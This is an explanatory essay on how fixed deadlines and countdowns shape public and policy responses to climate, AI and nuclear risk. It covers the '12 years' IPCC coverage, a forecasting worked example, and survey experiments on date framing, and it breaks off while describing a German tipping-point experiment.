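# How fixed deadlines affect public and policy responses to technological risk

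## Kinds of deadline, and how a forecast becomes one

Warnings about large risks often come with a date. Climate campaigners have named 2030, some AI researchers have named years in the late 2020s, and a group of nuclear scientists keeps a clock set close to midnight. Deadline framing presents a risk as something that will arrive, or that people must deal with, by a stated time. That time can be a calendar year ("by 2030", a date frame) or the time remaining ("in four years", a time-left frame). People who use deadlines hope that a date will make a slow or abstract danger feel urgent. Critics worry that it will frighten the public into giving up, or damage experts' credibility when the date passes. Most research on these effects comes from climate communication, with some older material from nuclear politics and newer material from the pandemic.

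The word "deadline" covers at least five kinds of date, which differ most in what it means when the date passes.

### Five things called deadlines

The calendar fixes a few deadlines. Many older computer programs stored the year as two digits, so they would read 1 January 2000 as a date in 1900, and no government or company could postpone the date. When a deadline like this passes, everyone finds out at once whether the repairs were good enough, but not whether they were necessary.

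A forecast date is an estimate of when an event will happen. The 2025 scenario *AI 2027* popularized one such date with a story in which AI overtakes human researchers in 2027. If a forecast year passes without the event, the forecaster may have been wrong or may have made a sensible estimate of something very uncertain, and the missed date seldom shows which.

Other dates are calculated from a physical quantity. Warming from carbon dioxide rises almost in proportion to the total humanity has emitted, so a temperature limit implies a limit on total emissions. Subtracting past emissions leaves the "remaining carbon budget", and dividing that by a year's emissions gives the number of years until it runs out. *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026) puts the budget for an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C at 130 billion tonnes from the start of 2026.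 At 42 billion tonnes a year, that would last a little more than three years.

When the three years are up, the odds of staying under 1.5 °C without later removing carbon from the air drop below 50%. The temperature need not reach 1.5 °C at that moment, because past emissions may cause further warming and because other gases and particles also heat and cool the planet. From the current level and rate of warming, Forster and colleagues expect human-caused warming to reach 1.5 °C around 2030.

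The countdown is also much less certain than it looks. By their figures, each 1,000 billion tonnes adds about 0.45 °C, so revising the estimate of past warming by one hundredth of a degree moves the budget by about 22 billion tonnes, or half a year of emissions. Success or failure in cutting the other gases moves it by around 200 billion tonnes either way, which is more than the whole budget. University of Leeds' *Scientists find three years left of remaining carbon budget for 1.5°C* records that the same project had announced the same 130 billion tonnes and "three years" a year earlier. The countdown had not shortened despite twelve months of near-record emissions, probably in part because the estimate of past warming was revised slightly downward.

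People's actions can also move a budget date. In *Why setting a climate deadline is dangerous*, Asayama, Bellamy and colleagues (2019) point out that cutting emissions delays the date, reaching net zero (emitting no more carbon than is removed) stops the budget from shrinking, and removing carbon on a large scale would restore some of it.

A symbolic clock conveys urgency without setting a date. The hands of the Doomsday Clock, which the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* created in 1947 and resets every year, represent its board's judgement rather than an amount of real time. Asayama (2021), in *Threshold, budget and deadline*, compares it with the Carbon Clock of the Mercator Research Institute in Germany, which counts down the seconds until the carbon budget runs out. The two look alike, and both serve to make people feel that time is short, but only the Carbon Clock predicts a date that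 could turn out to be wrong.

Some deadlines are targets that a government or international body chooses. In 1996 the United Nations undertook to halve the proportion of undernourished people by 2015, and in 2000 it set the same date for halving extreme poverty. Such a target is a promise to be kept or broken by its date, but whoever set it can also adjust it. Herr's *Stop the Clock* cites the anthropologist Jason Hickel's charge that the UN met the poverty goal partly by moving the baseline from 2000 back to 1990 and by changing the poverty line.

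Each of these kinds of deadline is legitimate, but problems arise when people repeat a date of one kind as though it were another. The best-documented case is the claim that the world had "12 years".

### From model pathways to "12 years"

In October 2018 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the UN body that assesses climate research for governments, published a special report on 1.5 °C of warming. Its *Summary for Policymakers* (Allen, Babiker and colleagues, 2018) reported that in model pathways that keep warming to 1.5 °C, or exceed it only slightly and temporarily, carbon dioxide emissions fall by about 45% from 2010 levels by 2030 and reach net zero around 2050.

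This describes a collection of computer scenarios. Emissions fell by roughly that much in the scenarios that stayed within the warming limit. The middle half of these had cuts of between 40% and 60% by 2030 and reached net zero between 2045 and 2055. Allen and colleagues noted that the four pathways they chose as illustrations "do not indicate requirements".

The same summary included figures that could support other countdowns. At the current rate, warming would probably reach 1.5 °C between 2030 and 2052, which is 12 to 34 years from 2018. The remaining carbon budget was between 420 and 770 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, depending on the measure of global temperature and on whether the goal was an even or a two-in-three chance of limiting warming to 1.5 °C. At the emissions rate of the time, that budget would last 10 to 18 years, not counting uncertainties of several hundred billion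 tonnes.

The IPCC (2018) made the first rewording itself, writing in its press release that emissions "would need to fall by about 45 percent" by 2030. This wording left out the range and the pathways, and turned a description into a requirement. The change is fairly mild. The sentence before it still gives the condition (if warming is to stay at 1.5 °C), and "need" is a reasonable word if most of the scenarios that meet that goal involve deep cuts by 2030. But readers could no longer see that 2030 was a convenient year at which to read emissions off each pathway's curve, or that the curves differed.

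Newspapers made the larger change within hours. The Guardian's headline, *We have 12 years to limit climate change catastrophe, warns UN* (Watts, 2018), presented a milestone on the way to 2050 as the end of the time available to act. It replaced the target of cutting emissions by 45% by 2030, against which partial progress can be measured, with a countdown. It also used the word "catastrophe", although the scientists had described risks that grow with each increment of warming. The article itself gave the 45% figure and tied the 12 years to the 1.5 °C limit, so people who read all of it got something close to the original, but those who saw only the headline did not.

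Other newspapers took different numbers from the same document. The *Washington Post* said the world had "barely 10 years" to get climate change under control, according to Carbon Brief's roundup of that day's coverage, *Scientists urge deep rapid change to limit warming* (2018). *The Trouble With Climate Emergency Journalism*, in Issues in Science and Technology, quotes a *New York Times* headline that warned of a strong risk of crisis "as early as 2040". Writers thus drew deadlines of ten, twelve and twenty-two years from one report, depending on what they took the date to mark.

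Roz Pidcock, formerly head of communications for the IPCC working group on physical science, told Herr that coverage at first treated 2030 as a deadline for doing something, but that this later became "We've got twelve years to save the world." The stronger version treats 2030 as the date when something happens to people, rather than the date by which they should have acted. The US congresswoman Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez used both versions, but the stronger one came first. In an interview she voiced young people's fear that the world would end in twelve years without action on climate change, and in a later video, from April 2019, she spoke of 12 years left to cut emissions in half. Pidcock's two stages are therefore perhaps better read as two meanings in circulation together.

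Pidcock told Herr that the 2030 figure had caught her by surprise: "We never identified the 2030 figure as part of the messaging". That seems right about what her group meant to stress, but it slightly understates the panel's role. Although the IPCC did not announce a 12-year deadline, it did give reporters the 2030 figure, which is in the tenth paragraph of the press release. Bounegru (2020), in a study of how the report fared on YouTube, singles out the figure as a key statement in the release. Debra Roberts, a co-chair of the working group on impacts, also called the report "a line in the sand" in the *Guardian* story itself.

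Asayama and colleagues trace the twelve-year figure to the low end of the 12-to-34-year range for reaching 1.5 °C, while Herr traces it to the emissions milestone. The *Guardian* story is evidence for Herr's account, since it mentions 2030 only in connection with the cut in emissions. But both calculations happen to run from 2018 to 2030, which made it easy to switch between the two meanings without noticing.

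Myles Allen, a lead author of the IPCC report, objected to both meanings in *Why protesters should be wary of ‘12 years to climate breakdown’ rhetoric* (Allen, 2019). He accepted that warming could reach 1.5 °C by 2030, though his best estimate was around 2040. But he argued that another quarter of a degree would not feel like Armageddon to most of the teenagers then on strike, and asked what they would think when it arrived. He also disputed the idea that there were 12 years to act, because the scenarios called for immediate action and even then offered only a one-in-two to two-in-three chance of success. Reductions would still matter if the milestone were missed, since each further year without them would leave another 40 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for someone to clean up.

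There is more reason to pay attention to 2030 now than there was in 2018. Forster and colleagues now give it as roughly the central estimate for when warming will reach 1.5 °C, where it used to be the early edge of the range. Part of the shift comes from better data and methods, which put human-caused warming in 2017 about 0.1 °C higher than the IPCC report did. As a result, the world may miss an emissions milestone and cross the 1.5 °C threshold at about the same time. The new estimate does not support the claim that the world will end in 2030, though the public will have been told to expect that too.

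The budget arithmetic does not apply well to AI or nuclear war, because there is no agreed quantity that the world is using up at a measured rate. The losses in retelling probably do extend to other risks, since a headline can leave out the range and condition attached to any forecast.

### Why an honest date often passes quietly

An AI timeline is a forecast of when AI will reach some defined level of ability. The fullest way to state one is as a probability for each date, but a headline has room for only one date. That could be the median date, by which the forecaster gives the event a 50% chance of having happened, or the modal date, which is the single most likely one. These are the same if the forecast is symmetrical. Forecasts of new technology are usually lopsided, because the event cannot happen before today but could take decades, so the median and modal dates can be far apart.

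Suppose the years until an event follow a lognormal distribution with a median of 4 and a sigma of 0.8. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, so a wait of more than twice the median is as likely as a wait of less than half the median. Sigma sets the width of the curve, and a sigma of 0.8 means the forecaster is about two-thirds sure that the wait will be between 1.8 and 8.9 years.

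The modal, or most likely, date is the median multiplied by e^(−σ²), which is 4 × e^(−0.64), or about 2.1 years. The chance that the event has happened by then is the area of the bell curve more than 0.8 standard deviations below its centre, about 21%. So a forecaster who publishes the most likely date, and whose probabilities are exactly right, will see that date pass without the event almost four times in five. This chance depends only on sigma. The less certain the forecaster, the earlier the modal date falls relative to the median, and the less likely the event is to have happened by then.

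If the 2.1 years pass with no event and no other news, the forecaster rules out the 21% probability assigned to that period and splits the remaining 79% in half to find the new median. It falls where the original curve reaches about 61%, which is 5.0 years from the start instead of 4.0. The forecast date is now a year later, although the forecaster has not changed their mind about anything.

| Years gone by without the event | Original chance of the event by then | Median date now (years from the start) | Median wait still ahead (years) |
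|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| 1 | 4% | 4.2 | 3.2 |
| 2.1 | 21% | 5.0 | 2.9 |
| 4 | 50% | 6.9 | 2.9 |
| 6 | 69% | 9.1 | 3.1 |

As the last column shows, this forecaster will say "about three years" are left whether asked after one, two, four or six years. Each answer follows from the original forecast, but to an outsider the forecaster seems to keep postponing the deadline.

If the date passes and nothing happens, that is still weak evidence against the forecaster. Suppose an observer is initially undecided between this forecast and a sceptic's, which has the same sigma but a median of 20 years. The sceptic gave a 99.8% chance that nothing would have happened by year 2.1, and the forecaster gave 79%. The observer's confidence in the shorter forecast should fall from 50% to about 44%. If public trust falls much further than that, people have read the modal date as a promise. Real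 forecasters also get other news along the way, which may move the date earlier or later. The example shows only that a receding date is not in itself a sign of bad faith or bad forecasting.

### Reading the experiments

Much of the evidence on how people respond to dates comes from survey experiments, in which researchers show different messages to randomly chosen groups and compare their answers. Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse ran one on the "12 years" message, described in the University of Central Florida's *Deadlines May Be Effective in Building Support for Climate Change Action*. They randomly assigned more than 1,000 members of an online panel to three groups. One group read a news article that gave a deadline for meaningful climate action, another read an article that mentioned the deadline and then refuted it, and a control group read nothing. Random assignment should have made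 the groups alike on average beforehand, so any later difference larger than chance would produce is the effect of what they read.

People who read the deadline article supported political action more than those who read nothing, but simply reading about climate change might have raised their support. Readers of the refutation article are a useful comparison because they had also thought about the subject, and their support for political action did not differ significantly from the control group's. This does not establish that the date made the difference, because a result that just passes a significance test can be nearly the same size as one that just fails it. Isolating the effect of the date would require comparing the two articles' readers with each other. Even the significant gap between the deadline readers and the control group may be small, since "significant" means only that chance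 alone would rarely produce such a gap.

Survey participants can tell a researcher that the government should give climate change priority without giving anything up or accepting cuts elsewhere in the budget. Some also give the answer they think the researcher wants. Outside the survey, most people never finish the article, hear the opposite view the same week, and have to give something up when asked to act, such as money for a higher bill, a free afternoon, or a vote they would rather cast on another issue. Even sincere and lasting support still has to get through parties and legislatures before it changes a policy. A survey experiment can therefore give good evidence that wording changes what people say, but much weaker evidence about what they will do next month.

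For a dated warning to lead to action, the date has to make the danger feel urgent. People who feel the urgency then have to believe that action would help, or they may despair, and those who believe it have to act or get their governments to act. After the date passes, with or without the event, how people interpret the outcome affects how much they trust whoever names the next date.

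## What a nearer date does to urgency and to support for policy

People who put a date on a danger are usually trying to reduce its psychological distance, which is how far away it feels. An event can feel distant because it lies years ahead, because it will happen somewhere else or to other people, or because it may never happen. Much of the research on this draws on construal level theory, which holds that people picture distant events abstractly and near ones concretely, and that concrete dangers worry them more.

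There is fairly good experimental evidence that wording or a date can make a danger feel closer. The evidence that people who feel closer to a danger want more from their government is much weaker, and the experiment that gave people different dates for the arrival of job-destroying AI found no increase in support for policy.

Wording can change how near a hazard feels even when the facts stay the same. In *When a Day Means More than a Year*, Chandran and Menon (2004) described health hazards as occurring either every day or every year. Both phrases refer to the present, but across three studies, people who read "every day" found the hazard nearer and more concrete, thought they were more at risk and were more willing to take precautions.

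### Years left or a calendar year

"By 2040" and "within 15 years" can describe the same moment. Tetik and Faro (2025) compared the two frames in *Temporal Frames of Environmental Threats*, a conference version of a paper since published in the *Journal of Consumer Research* as *The Final Countdown*. Of the articles they analysed from 24 years of online climate news, 93% used a date frame. Editors have a practical reason to prefer dates, since a calendar year does not need updating.

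Earlier research gave editors little reason to change. When people expect to receive money, the wait feels longer if they are told the number of months than if they are told the date. Tetik and Faro suspected that this was because the event was pleasant. They asked 201 people to imagine either receiving or paying $3,500, and to say whether "in October 2023" or "in 5 months" made the wait feel shorter. Of those who imagined receiving the money, 58% chose the date, while 62% of those who imagined paying chose the number of months.

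The same researchers then tested environmental threats. About 400 people read that, if deforestation continued at its current rate, the Amazon rainforest would become a savannah either "by 2064" or "in 41 years", and rated how long that felt from 1 (very short) to 7 (very long). The average was 2.46 for the date and 2.17 for the time left, a gap of about a fifth of a standard deviation. Another 150 people saw both versions of a headline about drought. Of these, 53% found the time-left version more urgent, 24% found the date version more urgent, and the rest saw no difference. The Amazon study is the better guide to ordinary reading, because people rarely see two wordings of one headline side by side.

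The effect disappeared when there was no threat. Tetik and Faro told 800 people that Andean bears would either be extinct or have a healthy population, by 2063 or within 40 years. For extinction, giving the time left instead of the date lowered the rating of how long that time felt from 2.60 to 2.11. For a healthy population, the ratings were 4.31 and 4.23, a difference that chance could easily produce. The threat of extinction had about four times the effect of the wording, making the 40 years feel almost two points shorter.

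According to London Business School's *What people need to hear to grasp urgency of climate change*, the published paper is based on eight online experiments and a field study, and its explanation is that stating a deadline as time left gives readers a sense of time counting down. King's Business School's *Is that the time* (2026) gives the same explanation, saying that a calendar year draws attention to a distant point, whereas an interval draws attention to how little time remains before it.

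The field study tested the comparison outside a questionnaire. A news app sent 23,035 users a notification that drought would displace 700 million people, either "by 2030" or "in 7 years". Of those who got the date, 1.9% opened the article, compared with 2.5% of those who got the number of years. London Business School puts the relative gain at 25%, a little less than these rounded figures imply. The absolute gain was five or six more readers per thousand notifications, and more than 97% of users in each group did not open the article. A click may also reflect curiosity more than concern. Since most climate headlines give a date, some of the appeal of "in 7 years" could be its novelty, which would wear off if every editor used it.

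In the last of the conference studies, 295 people chose which of two charities should receive $100, knowing that the researchers would carry out one randomly selected participant's choice. One charity protected leatherback turtles, which all participants read would be extinct by 2060. The other protected Andean bears, and Tetik and Faro described their extinction either by its date, 2062, or by the time left. The bears were chosen by 41% of participants given the date and 54% of those given the time left. London Business School describes this as people being "more likely to contribute", but participants were not spending their own money and had to choose one of the charities. The result shows that stating the time left can shift money from one cause to another, but not that it makes people more generous or increases total donations.

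None of these studies measured support for any policy or showed people the same countdown again a year later, even though the public sees countdowns repeated over the years. The number of years left often doesn't fall between repetitions, as with the carbon budget and the AI forecast described earlier. If time-left wording works because people feel time running down, an unchanged number could weaken or reverse the effect. Tetik and Faro measured the effect only the first time people saw the wording, so their results may not apply to repeated countdowns.

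The basic finding probably extends beyond the environment, since it also appeared for a bill due in five months, and Chandran and Menon found something similar for health. Whether it extends to AI or nuclear war is less clear. The environmental messages covered intervals of 7 to 41 years and presented the event as a settled prediction, whereas some AI forecasts name a date only two or three years away, and careful ones attach a probability. A reader who doubts that the event will happen may not care how the writer phrases the date. More evidence on collective action may come from a large international field experiment on plastic pollution, which is testing the time-left frame with the campaign group Break Free From Plastic, according to London Business School's *How LBS sustainability research influences business practice and policy*.

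### "12 years" and government priority

In Patrice Kohl and Neil Stenhouse's experiment on the "12 years" message, the deadline article raised support for government action significantly above the control group's, but the article refuting the deadline did not. According to the University of Central Florida, people who read the deadline article also rated climate change as more severe than the control group did and were more confident that they could do something about it, both individually and together. Those who read the refutation were also more confident, which Kohl suggests was because it said that action at any time makes a difference. People therefore did not need to believe in a deadline to feel capable of acting. If the deadline had an effect of its own, it was probably to increase the sense of threat.

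That would fit the idea that a date creates urgency and urgency creates support. But no article in the experiment described the same danger without mentioning a date. The refutation is an imperfect substitute because its readers also saw the deadline, along with an argument that the situation was less hopeless than they might have heard.

The result is good evidence against the prediction that "12 years" would make most people give up immediately. It is weaker evidence that the deadline would help to pass a law, because respondents can call climate change a government priority without having to sacrifice anything.

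### AI in 2026, 2030 or 2060

A cleaner test is to change only the date in the message. The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang did this with AI and jobs, in a paper whose abstract appears in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). In March 2024 they randomly assigned 2,440 US adults to four groups. Three groups read that experts expected "transformative AI", able to replace workers in many professions, by 2026, 2030 or 2060, and the fourth read no timeline. The professions ranged from software engineers and legal clerks to teachers and nurses, according to the university's longer account, *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025).

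In general, the nearer dates did not make people more concerned about losing jobs. They also did not raise support for limits on automation, funding to retrain workers, or a universal basic income (a regular payment to everyone, whether or not they work). Menon and Zhang also combined the three groups that had read a forecast and found that they were more concerned about technological unemployment than the control group, but their views on policy were no different.

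Hearing about the AI risk had some effect on concern, but moving its arrival by 34 years had no clear effect on anything. In both the AI and climate experiments, people who read a warning became more worried than people who did not, but neither experiment shows that a nearer date worried them more than a later one would have. The main difference is that the climate warning also raised support for government action and the AI warning did not.

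The university's longer account first says that shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their jobs, but later says that only the 2060 forecast significantly raised this worry. The second statement fits the abstract better, but it is the opposite of what psychological distance would predict, since 2060 was by far the most distant date.

Menon and Zhang suggest that people may have found 2060 more credible than a claim of imminent disruption. The result could also be due to chance. Suppose the four groups were equal, with 610 people each, and every version of the forecast raised worry by the same small amount, 0.11 standard deviations. Each version would then have had about an even chance of differing significantly from the control group. It would not be surprising if only one of the three did, and which one would be random. The three groups combined would have had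 a better chance of showing a significant effect, about two in three, and an increase in concern did appear when they were combined. Without a direct comparison between the 2060 and 2026 groups, it is hard to say that the later date had a distinct effect.

### What people already expected

The credibility explanation still deserves attention, because the forecasts hardly changed people's own expectations. Asked when AI would automate their jobs and other people's, participants who had read a forecast gave slightly earlier dates, but UC Merced describes the change as not meaningful. Most people who read that job-replacing AI would arrive by 2026 evidently did not believe it. The experiment therefore tests the effect of publishing a near date much better than the effect of the public accepting one.

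If people already expected AI soon, a near date would have told them little. There is some evidence that Americans did. Sentience Institute's *Public opinion on AI safety* describes a nationally representative survey from 2023 in which the median guess was that AI would have "general intelligence" in two years, and that human-level AI and superintelligence (AI far more capable than people) would arrive in five. A forecast of 2026 or 2030 would not have surprised someone who held those views in 2024. But 2060 would have been much later than they expected, so people who read that forecast should have worried less than the control group. Menon and Zhang found no such difference.

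Swedes gave very different answers in 2024. For *When Will AI Transform Society*, Fors Connolly, Hjerm and Kalucza (2025) asked 1,026 people whether AI would ever cause each of several outcomes, then asked those who said yes when it would happen.

| What AI might lead to | Within 10 years | Later | Never |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major medical breakthroughs | 57% | 25% | 17% |
| Major increase in unemployment | 28% | 13% | 59% |
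| Machines that do all jobs as well as people | 13% | 15% | 72% |
| Superintelligence beyond human control | 10% | 25% | 66% |

Most respondents thought AI would never cause a major rise in unemployment, and almost three-quarters thought machines would never match people at every job. Only a quarter of the people Fors Connolly and colleagues invited took part, and those who did may have been unusually interested in the subject, but the difference from the American survey is far too large for that to explain.

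Much of the difference probably comes from how the questions are worded. "Human-level AI" and "machines that do all jobs as well as people" sound similar, but they bring different things to mind. Wording affects even AI researchers' answers. Fors Connolly and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which researchers gave an even chance that machines would outperform people at every task by 2047, but that every occupation would be fully automated only by 2116. A member of the public could consistently believe that a chatbot will soon be as intelligent as a person and that no machine will ever do a nurse's job.

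Menon and Zhang's forecasts were about jobs, so the Swedish answers may be the better guide to what their participants believed, although they come from another country. Someone who thinks mass automation will never happen would have to change their mind a lot to accept even 2060, and 2026 may sound so extreme that it discredits the source. That would explain why the dates moved expectations so little and why the most distant one did at least as well as the others. This is a guess, because the study did not test how credible people found each forecast.

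Both surveys are also old by the standards of the field. AI systems have improved a great deal since 2024, and a forecast of major job losses within four years may sound less outlandish now. The same experiment might produce a different result today if disbelief kept the forecast from increasing support for policy, but not if the reason was that worry doesn't lead people to support policy.

### Whether the policies or the wording explain the difference

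Kohl and Stenhouse asked how high a priority climate change should be, while Menon and Zhang asked about particular measures. People can agree that a problem is urgent and reject every proposed solution. A basic income and retraining compensate for job losses without preventing them, so a person could become more afraid of automation and still think that a basic income is too expensive. This might explain some of the gap between the findings, but it does not easily explain why nearer dates also failed to raise support for the third measure, limits on automation, which would address the threat directly.

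People could also have had fixed views before they read anything. Party loyalty seems unlikely to have fixed their views on AI in general. Battiston, Boffa and colleagues (2026) surveyed 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy to find out why AI has not become a strongly polarizing issue in advanced democracies. But a basic income was a familiar proposal long before the latest AI systems, so people could easily have had settled opinions about it. Zhang had already concluded in *No Rage Against the Machines* (2022) that the threat of automation does not change policy preferences. So the later result probably has something to do with automation as a topic, and not only with the three dates used in the experiment.

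The wording of the date is a more attractive explanation, but its expected effect is small. The AI forecasts named a calendar year, whereas "12 years" gives the time left, which had a stronger effect in Tetik and Faro's experiments. Perhaps "in two years" would have made the forecast feel nearer than "by 2026" did. But time-left wording moved people's sense of time by only 0.2 to 0.4 standard deviations when they accepted that the threat was coming. Moving the date from 2060 to 2026 is a much larger change than rewording it, and that failed to increase support. None of these experiments gave people both kinds of wording and then asked about policy, so time-left wording might still increase support.

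### When risks feel close and opinions stay put

Other experiments have tried to make distant risks feel close without changing their date. Some succeeded, so they can test more directly than Menon and Zhang could whether feeling that a risk is close affects support for policy.

Ashkinaze, Zhou and colleagues (2026) used the strongest manipulation, in *The As-If Machine*. They built a program that asks people about their lives, then uses language models to help them write a story in which a policy problem happens to them. In the first experiment (1,007 people), the writer waited 14 months in the story to see a medical specialist because the government had cut training grants. In the second (894 people), a cyberattack on satellites disrupted the writer's daily life. Comparison groups either read a professionally written story on the same broad subject or used the program to write about something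 unrelated, such as meeting a celebrity.

Compared with reading a story, writing one's own made the risk feel closer by 0.36 standard deviations for science funding and 0.38 for satellites. The effects on policy attitudes were very unequal:

| Comparison | Closeness: science funding | Closeness: satellites | Policy attitudes: science funding | Policy attitudes: satellites |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Against reading a story | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.16 | 0.54 |
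| Against unrelated writing | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.10 (within chance) | 0.67 |

(Effects are in standard deviations.)

The same gain in closeness thus went with a large change of opinion on one subject and a small one on the other. Part of the difference may come from measurement, since Ashkinaze and colleagues replaced two policy questions with seven that were more sensitive in the second experiment. But familiarity also seems to matter. In the science funding experiment, support rose by 0.32 standard deviations, relative to reading a story, among people who said they knew little about the subject, and hardly changed among those who knew more. Someone who has never thought about satellite security has no opinion to defend, but most adults have heard arguments about climate change for decades, so a new deadline is less likely to change their minds.

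Ashkinaze and colleagues calculated that the feeling of closeness accounted for much of the change in attitudes. This is only suggestive, because they randomized the writing task and not the feeling of closeness, so something else about the task could have produced both the feeling and the change in attitudes.

Another experiment, *AI-Generated Letters from the Future* (Powdthavee, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2026), gave 1,654 American parents two descriptions of the climate in 2050, one with strong policies and one without. Some parents read a factual report, some read AI-written letters in the voice of a future stranger, and others read letters in the voice of their own child. The letters increased empathy for future generations, but their estimated effect on support for a package of climate policies was almost exactly zero. Letters in the child's voice did no better than letters in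 the stranger's.

That comparison has a flaw. As planned, Powdthavee and colleagues counted only participants who opened both scenarios, which left 659 who read the report but only 515 and 480 who read the letters. Parents who persisted with two letters may have differed from those who persisted with two reports, though it would take quite a coincidence for such a difference to cancel out a large real effect.

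Powdthavee and colleagues also give a reason to expect disappointing results from climate communication more widely. They cite the argument of van Valkengoed and colleagues (2023) that most people already see climate change as real and immediate, in which case messages can do little to make it feel closer. Correlational studies generally find that people who feel closer to climate change do more about it, but concern may also make the problem feel close.

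Social closeness may also be more useful than closeness in time. In *Behavioral interventions motivate action to address climate change*, Sinclair, Mann and Falk (2025) tested 17 exercises on 7,624 people. Some encouraged participants to think about the future, some stressed that their actions would work, and others made the issue relevant to them or to people they knew. Exercises that stressed social relevance increased sharing of news articles about climate change the most. Sharing an article is very different from supporting a tax, but the result suggests that campaigners may get more from telling people whom a danger affects than from telling them when it will happen.

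### How large an effect to expect

The best benchmark for these effects is *A registered report megastudy on the persuasiveness of the most-cited climate messages* (Voelkel, Ashokkumar and colleagues, 2026). It tested the ten most-cited strategies for climate messages on 13,544 Americans, using a plan that the journal had accepted before the data were collected. Six of the ten shifted several attitudes by 1 to 4 percentage points. The effects varied little between supporters of different parties. Separate replications with 3,216 people found only limited evidence that three highly cited strategies are persuasive.

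Those numbers affect how to interpret the two smaller experiments. If answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, Menon and Zhang would have had an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 4 points between any two of their groups of 610. They could reasonably rule out a large effect of nearer dates on policy support, but they could easily have missed an effect of 1 or 2 points, which is what a fairly successful climate message achieves.

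Kohl and Stenhouse's study, by contrast, was small. With a little over 330 people in each group, a difference had to be almost 4 points on the same scale to count as significant. That is the top of the range that Voelkel and colleagues found for the most-cited messages in the field. The "12 years" article may have been unusually persuasive, or comparing it with no article at all may have made its effect look larger. But small studies that can detect only large effects tend to overestimate the effects they report, so the true gain in support was probably lower. The two experiments are therefore compatible with the same modest effect, somewhere between nothing and a few points, and the contrast between their results may be due as much to sample size as to the difference between climate change and AI.

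A shift of 2 points could still matter to a campaign that reaches millions of people, if it lasted and people acted on it. The donation results are discouraging about whether people would act. No message in Voelkel and colleagues' test increased giving to environmental causes. In the experiment with letters from the future, the letters raised the share of parents who donated a 50-cent bonus by 3 or 4 percentage points, a difference that could be due to chance. Tetik and Faro found a much larger shift, 13 points towards the bears, but in the only experiment where the money belonged to somebody else.

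## Tipping points: what the public hears and how groups act before a threshold

People who warn about tipping points urge others to act before the world crosses a threshold, but they usually don't say where the threshold is or when the world will reach it. In survey experiments, such warnings have worried people barely more than ordinary climate messages. Game theorists are interested in thresholds because groups cooperate much better when everyone knows exactly where disaster starts, but nobody knows this for the large climate tipping points.

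### What a tipping point is

In *Integrating tipping point concepts across diverse systems*, Abrams, Pereira and colleagues (2026) reviewed how different sciences use the term "tipping point" and settled on three requirements. Change in the system must reinforce itself, a small extra push must be enough to start it, and the new state must be hard to reverse. For example, an ice sheet that has begun to collapse would not regrow if the temperature only fell back to where it was when the collapse began.

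They express the self-reinforcing part as a loop gain, g, which is the amount of further change that each unit of change produces. If g is 0.5, one unit leads to another half, then a quarter, and so on, for a total of 1/(1 − g), or 2 units. If g is 0.9, the total is 10 units, which is much larger but still finite. Once g reaches 1, there is no such limit, and the change drives itself until the system settles into a different state.

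By Abrams and colleagues' figures, each degree of Arctic warming removes about 2.5 million square kilometres of sea ice, and the darker water then adds 0.3 to 0.5 °C of regional warming. Because this added warming is less than the original degree, the feedback makes warming worse without running away. Kopp, Gilmore and colleagues (2025) write in *‘Tipping points’ confuse and can distract from urgent climate action* that summer sea ice was the first climate tipping point scientists proposed, but that they generally no longer count it as one.

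The word "point" is also a simplification. Whether the Amazon rainforest survives depends on temperature, rainfall, the severity of the dry season and how much forest people have cleared. Abrams and colleagues therefore describe the threshold as a surface running through combinations of these conditions. With more clearing, the forest can reach the threshold at a lower temperature.

The 1.5 °C limit, by contrast, is a policy benchmark that governments chose. Kopp and colleagues say they based it largely on evidence of economic harm and danger to vulnerable places. Nobody has shown that a large part of the climate system changes state at exactly that temperature. For the Atlantic Meridional Overturning Circulation (AMOC), the currents that carry warm water towards northern Europe, van Westen (2026) gives an estimated threshold of 4 °C of warming, with a range from 1.4 to 8 °C.

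A range like that is too wide to set a deadline. Suppose warming reaches 1.5 °C in 2030 and continues at a quarter of a degree per decade. It would already have passed 1.4 °C, and would reach 4 °C around 2130 and 8 °C around 2290. "Before the AMOC tips" could therefore mean any time from about now to about 2290.

Even if people knew the exact threshold, they would not know when the change will happen. Börner and Dijkstra (2026), in *To tip or not to tip*, distinguish crossing a threshold from tipping. A system may tip long after crossing its threshold, or avoid tipping if conditions return to the safe side soon enough. It may also tip without outside conditions crossing a threshold, because they changed too fast or because of a random fluctuation. Kopp and colleagues add that in some climate models the AMOC sometimes collapses and sometimes survives under identical emissions.

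### What people hear

In everyday English, a tipping point is a moment in time. For *An Up-HILL Battle* (2026), Macneill, Martin and colleagues held focus groups with 29 employees of the Met Office, the UK's national weather service. The meanings participants wrote down most often were "point of no return" and "irreversible". When they chose pictures to go with the phrase, three picked a clock because it suggested time was running out. The participants were volunteers at an organisation that studies the climate, so the general public's understanding may well be further from the scientific meaning.

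Few people can say what a climate tipping point is. Nadeau, Milkoreit and colleagues (2024), in *Missing the (tipping) point*, surveyed 851 Norwegians and classed 52% as having "no knowledge" based on their own answers. Only 13% could name a correct example or feature. Of the 153 people who tried, 46 mentioned that the change could not be undone and only 8 that it would accelerate.

The same researchers then gave about half the sample a short text on tipping points and the rest a text of similar length on climate change in general. Those who read about tipping points were slightly more concerned afterwards, by 0.14 standard deviations, or 0.08 after adjusting for participants' earlier answers.

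Nadeau and colleagues call this a very small effect. But if answers on a 100-point scale have a standard deviation of 25 points, as assumed earlier, it amounts to 2 to 3.5 points, about as much as the successful messages achieved in Voelkel and colleagues' large test. Tipping points therefore seem to be a fairly ordinary climate message, with less effect on public opinion than some scientists hoped.

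Nadeau and colleagues compare their result with an earlier experiment in Germany, which found no effect on risk perception. Researchers there randomly assigned 398 people to four groups. One group read that the climate would change steadily and watched a straight line rise across a graph. Another read that warming would pass tipping points and watched a line that steepened. A third read only general facts about climate change, and a fourth read nothing.

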